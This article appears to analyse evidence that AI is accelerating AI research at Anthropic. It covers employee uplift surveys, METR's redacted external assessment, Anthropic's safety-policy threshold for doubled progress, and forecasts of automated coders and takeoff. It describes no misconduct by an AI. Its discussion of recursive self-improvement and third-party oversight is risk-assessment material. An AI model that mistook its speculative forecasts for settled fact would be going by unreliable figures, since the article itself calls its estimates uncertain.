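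A survey can also measure time saved rather than the value of the work. An employee might use AI to write a tool in ten minutes instead of a day, but the tool may have little value if nobody would have written it without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having a third party interview employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample.

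The forecast dates of later milestones depend on whether this bias is constant. If employees always overstate the gain by the same factor, the measured doubling time is still right, and the forecast needs only a fixed delay. If they overstate it more as the models become more impressive, the true doubling time is longer, and the forecast needs a stretch. In the surveys that gave a doubling time of two months, the reported gain grew 12-fold in seven months. If the factor of overstatement tripled during that time, the true gain grew fourfold and doubled every three and a half months.

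Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic employees put the uplift from internal models at about 12 in early November, up from 4 in the April survey. The reported gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore rose from 3 to 11, doubling every 3.7 months. That is close to the AI Futures Project's corrected figure of three and a half months and faster than Kokotajlo's five. However, the 12 didn't come from a formal survey, and the question may not have been the same.

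### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the company's models improve instead of how fast its employees feel they are working. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

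The main measure that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that AECI grew by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of the speedup is about 2, but the evaluators wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

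AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers only tasks with clear answers.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also dropped an agreed check of how it allocates its computing power, though METR still rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

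Anthropic had an incentive to report a figure below 2, because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. In a public document in August, the company said AI hadn't yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that models from July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

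### From faster progress to labour uplift

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, forecasters can also learn something about uplift, because AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2 to double overall progress.

Cotra divides growth in effective compute between more training compute and better algorithms, and AI's help speeds up only the algorithms. If the two contributed equally before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments hasn't changed, labour uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9.

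New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. That is far more useful than having ten times as many researchers. The estimate could easily be off by a large factor, but it is close to the 12 that employees report.

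An uplift of 10 would be far ahead of Kokotajlo's August forecast. With a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, uplift should have reached only about 2.5 by November. At a coding uplift of 10, the Automated Coder's target of 20 is about one doubling away, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2027 instead of May 2028. This fixed lead of 13 months comes entirely from changing the present uplift. The calculation uses Cotra's figure for research labour as the coding uplift, which is probably cautious, since AI helps with coding more than with other tasks.

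The forecasters reacted similarly. Kokotajlo had given even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will probably come in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

Stretching the *AI 2027* timeline would have placed the current speedup from AI about 13 months too late. Lifland and colleagues put that speedup, a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario, which implies that the scenario reaches it around April 2027. At the 75% pace from the August grading, that date moves to December 2027. The grading wasn't necessarily wrong about the indicators it measured, but it gave uplift a very low score, and uplift turned out to be the indicator that changed fastest.

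Forecasters who didn't rely on a time stretch were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### Is AI really the cause?

All of this depends on the 80%, and the evidence for it is mostly secret. The most interesting public objection is a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong. When the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise twice as fast in 2024, most of the acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models didn't speed up. Anthropic's progress also sped up, by a factor of about 2, in late 2025. Nobody thinks AI agents caused OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

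METR partly agrees about late 2025 but attributes the continuing speed in 2026 mostly to AI. Nobody outside can check that judgement.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, it was a shift to a new speed at one company, and 29 points a year is the speed to extrapolate, at least until the gains run out. If AI's help caused it, better models should bring more help, and the speed should keep rising. By late 2027, Anthropic's models would be well above a straight line drawn through 2026 if AI's help is driving progress, and near or below it if reinforcement learning is. Measuring the current speed more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it is the same under both.

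Even if AI caused the speed-up, progress may not keep getting faster. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before, but he has changed his mind much less about the second. The pace of progress has roughly doubled without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against such bottlenecks appearing early. They could still appear later, when labour has grown so much that experiments are the scarce input.

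Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Davidson writes that some algorithms may only work at larger scales, in which case researchers can't discover them any faster than companies add computing power. A forecaster who shares that worry should expect AI's help to shorten the wait for the Automated Coder by much more than it shortens the takeoff afterwards, so a single multiplier can't describe both periods.
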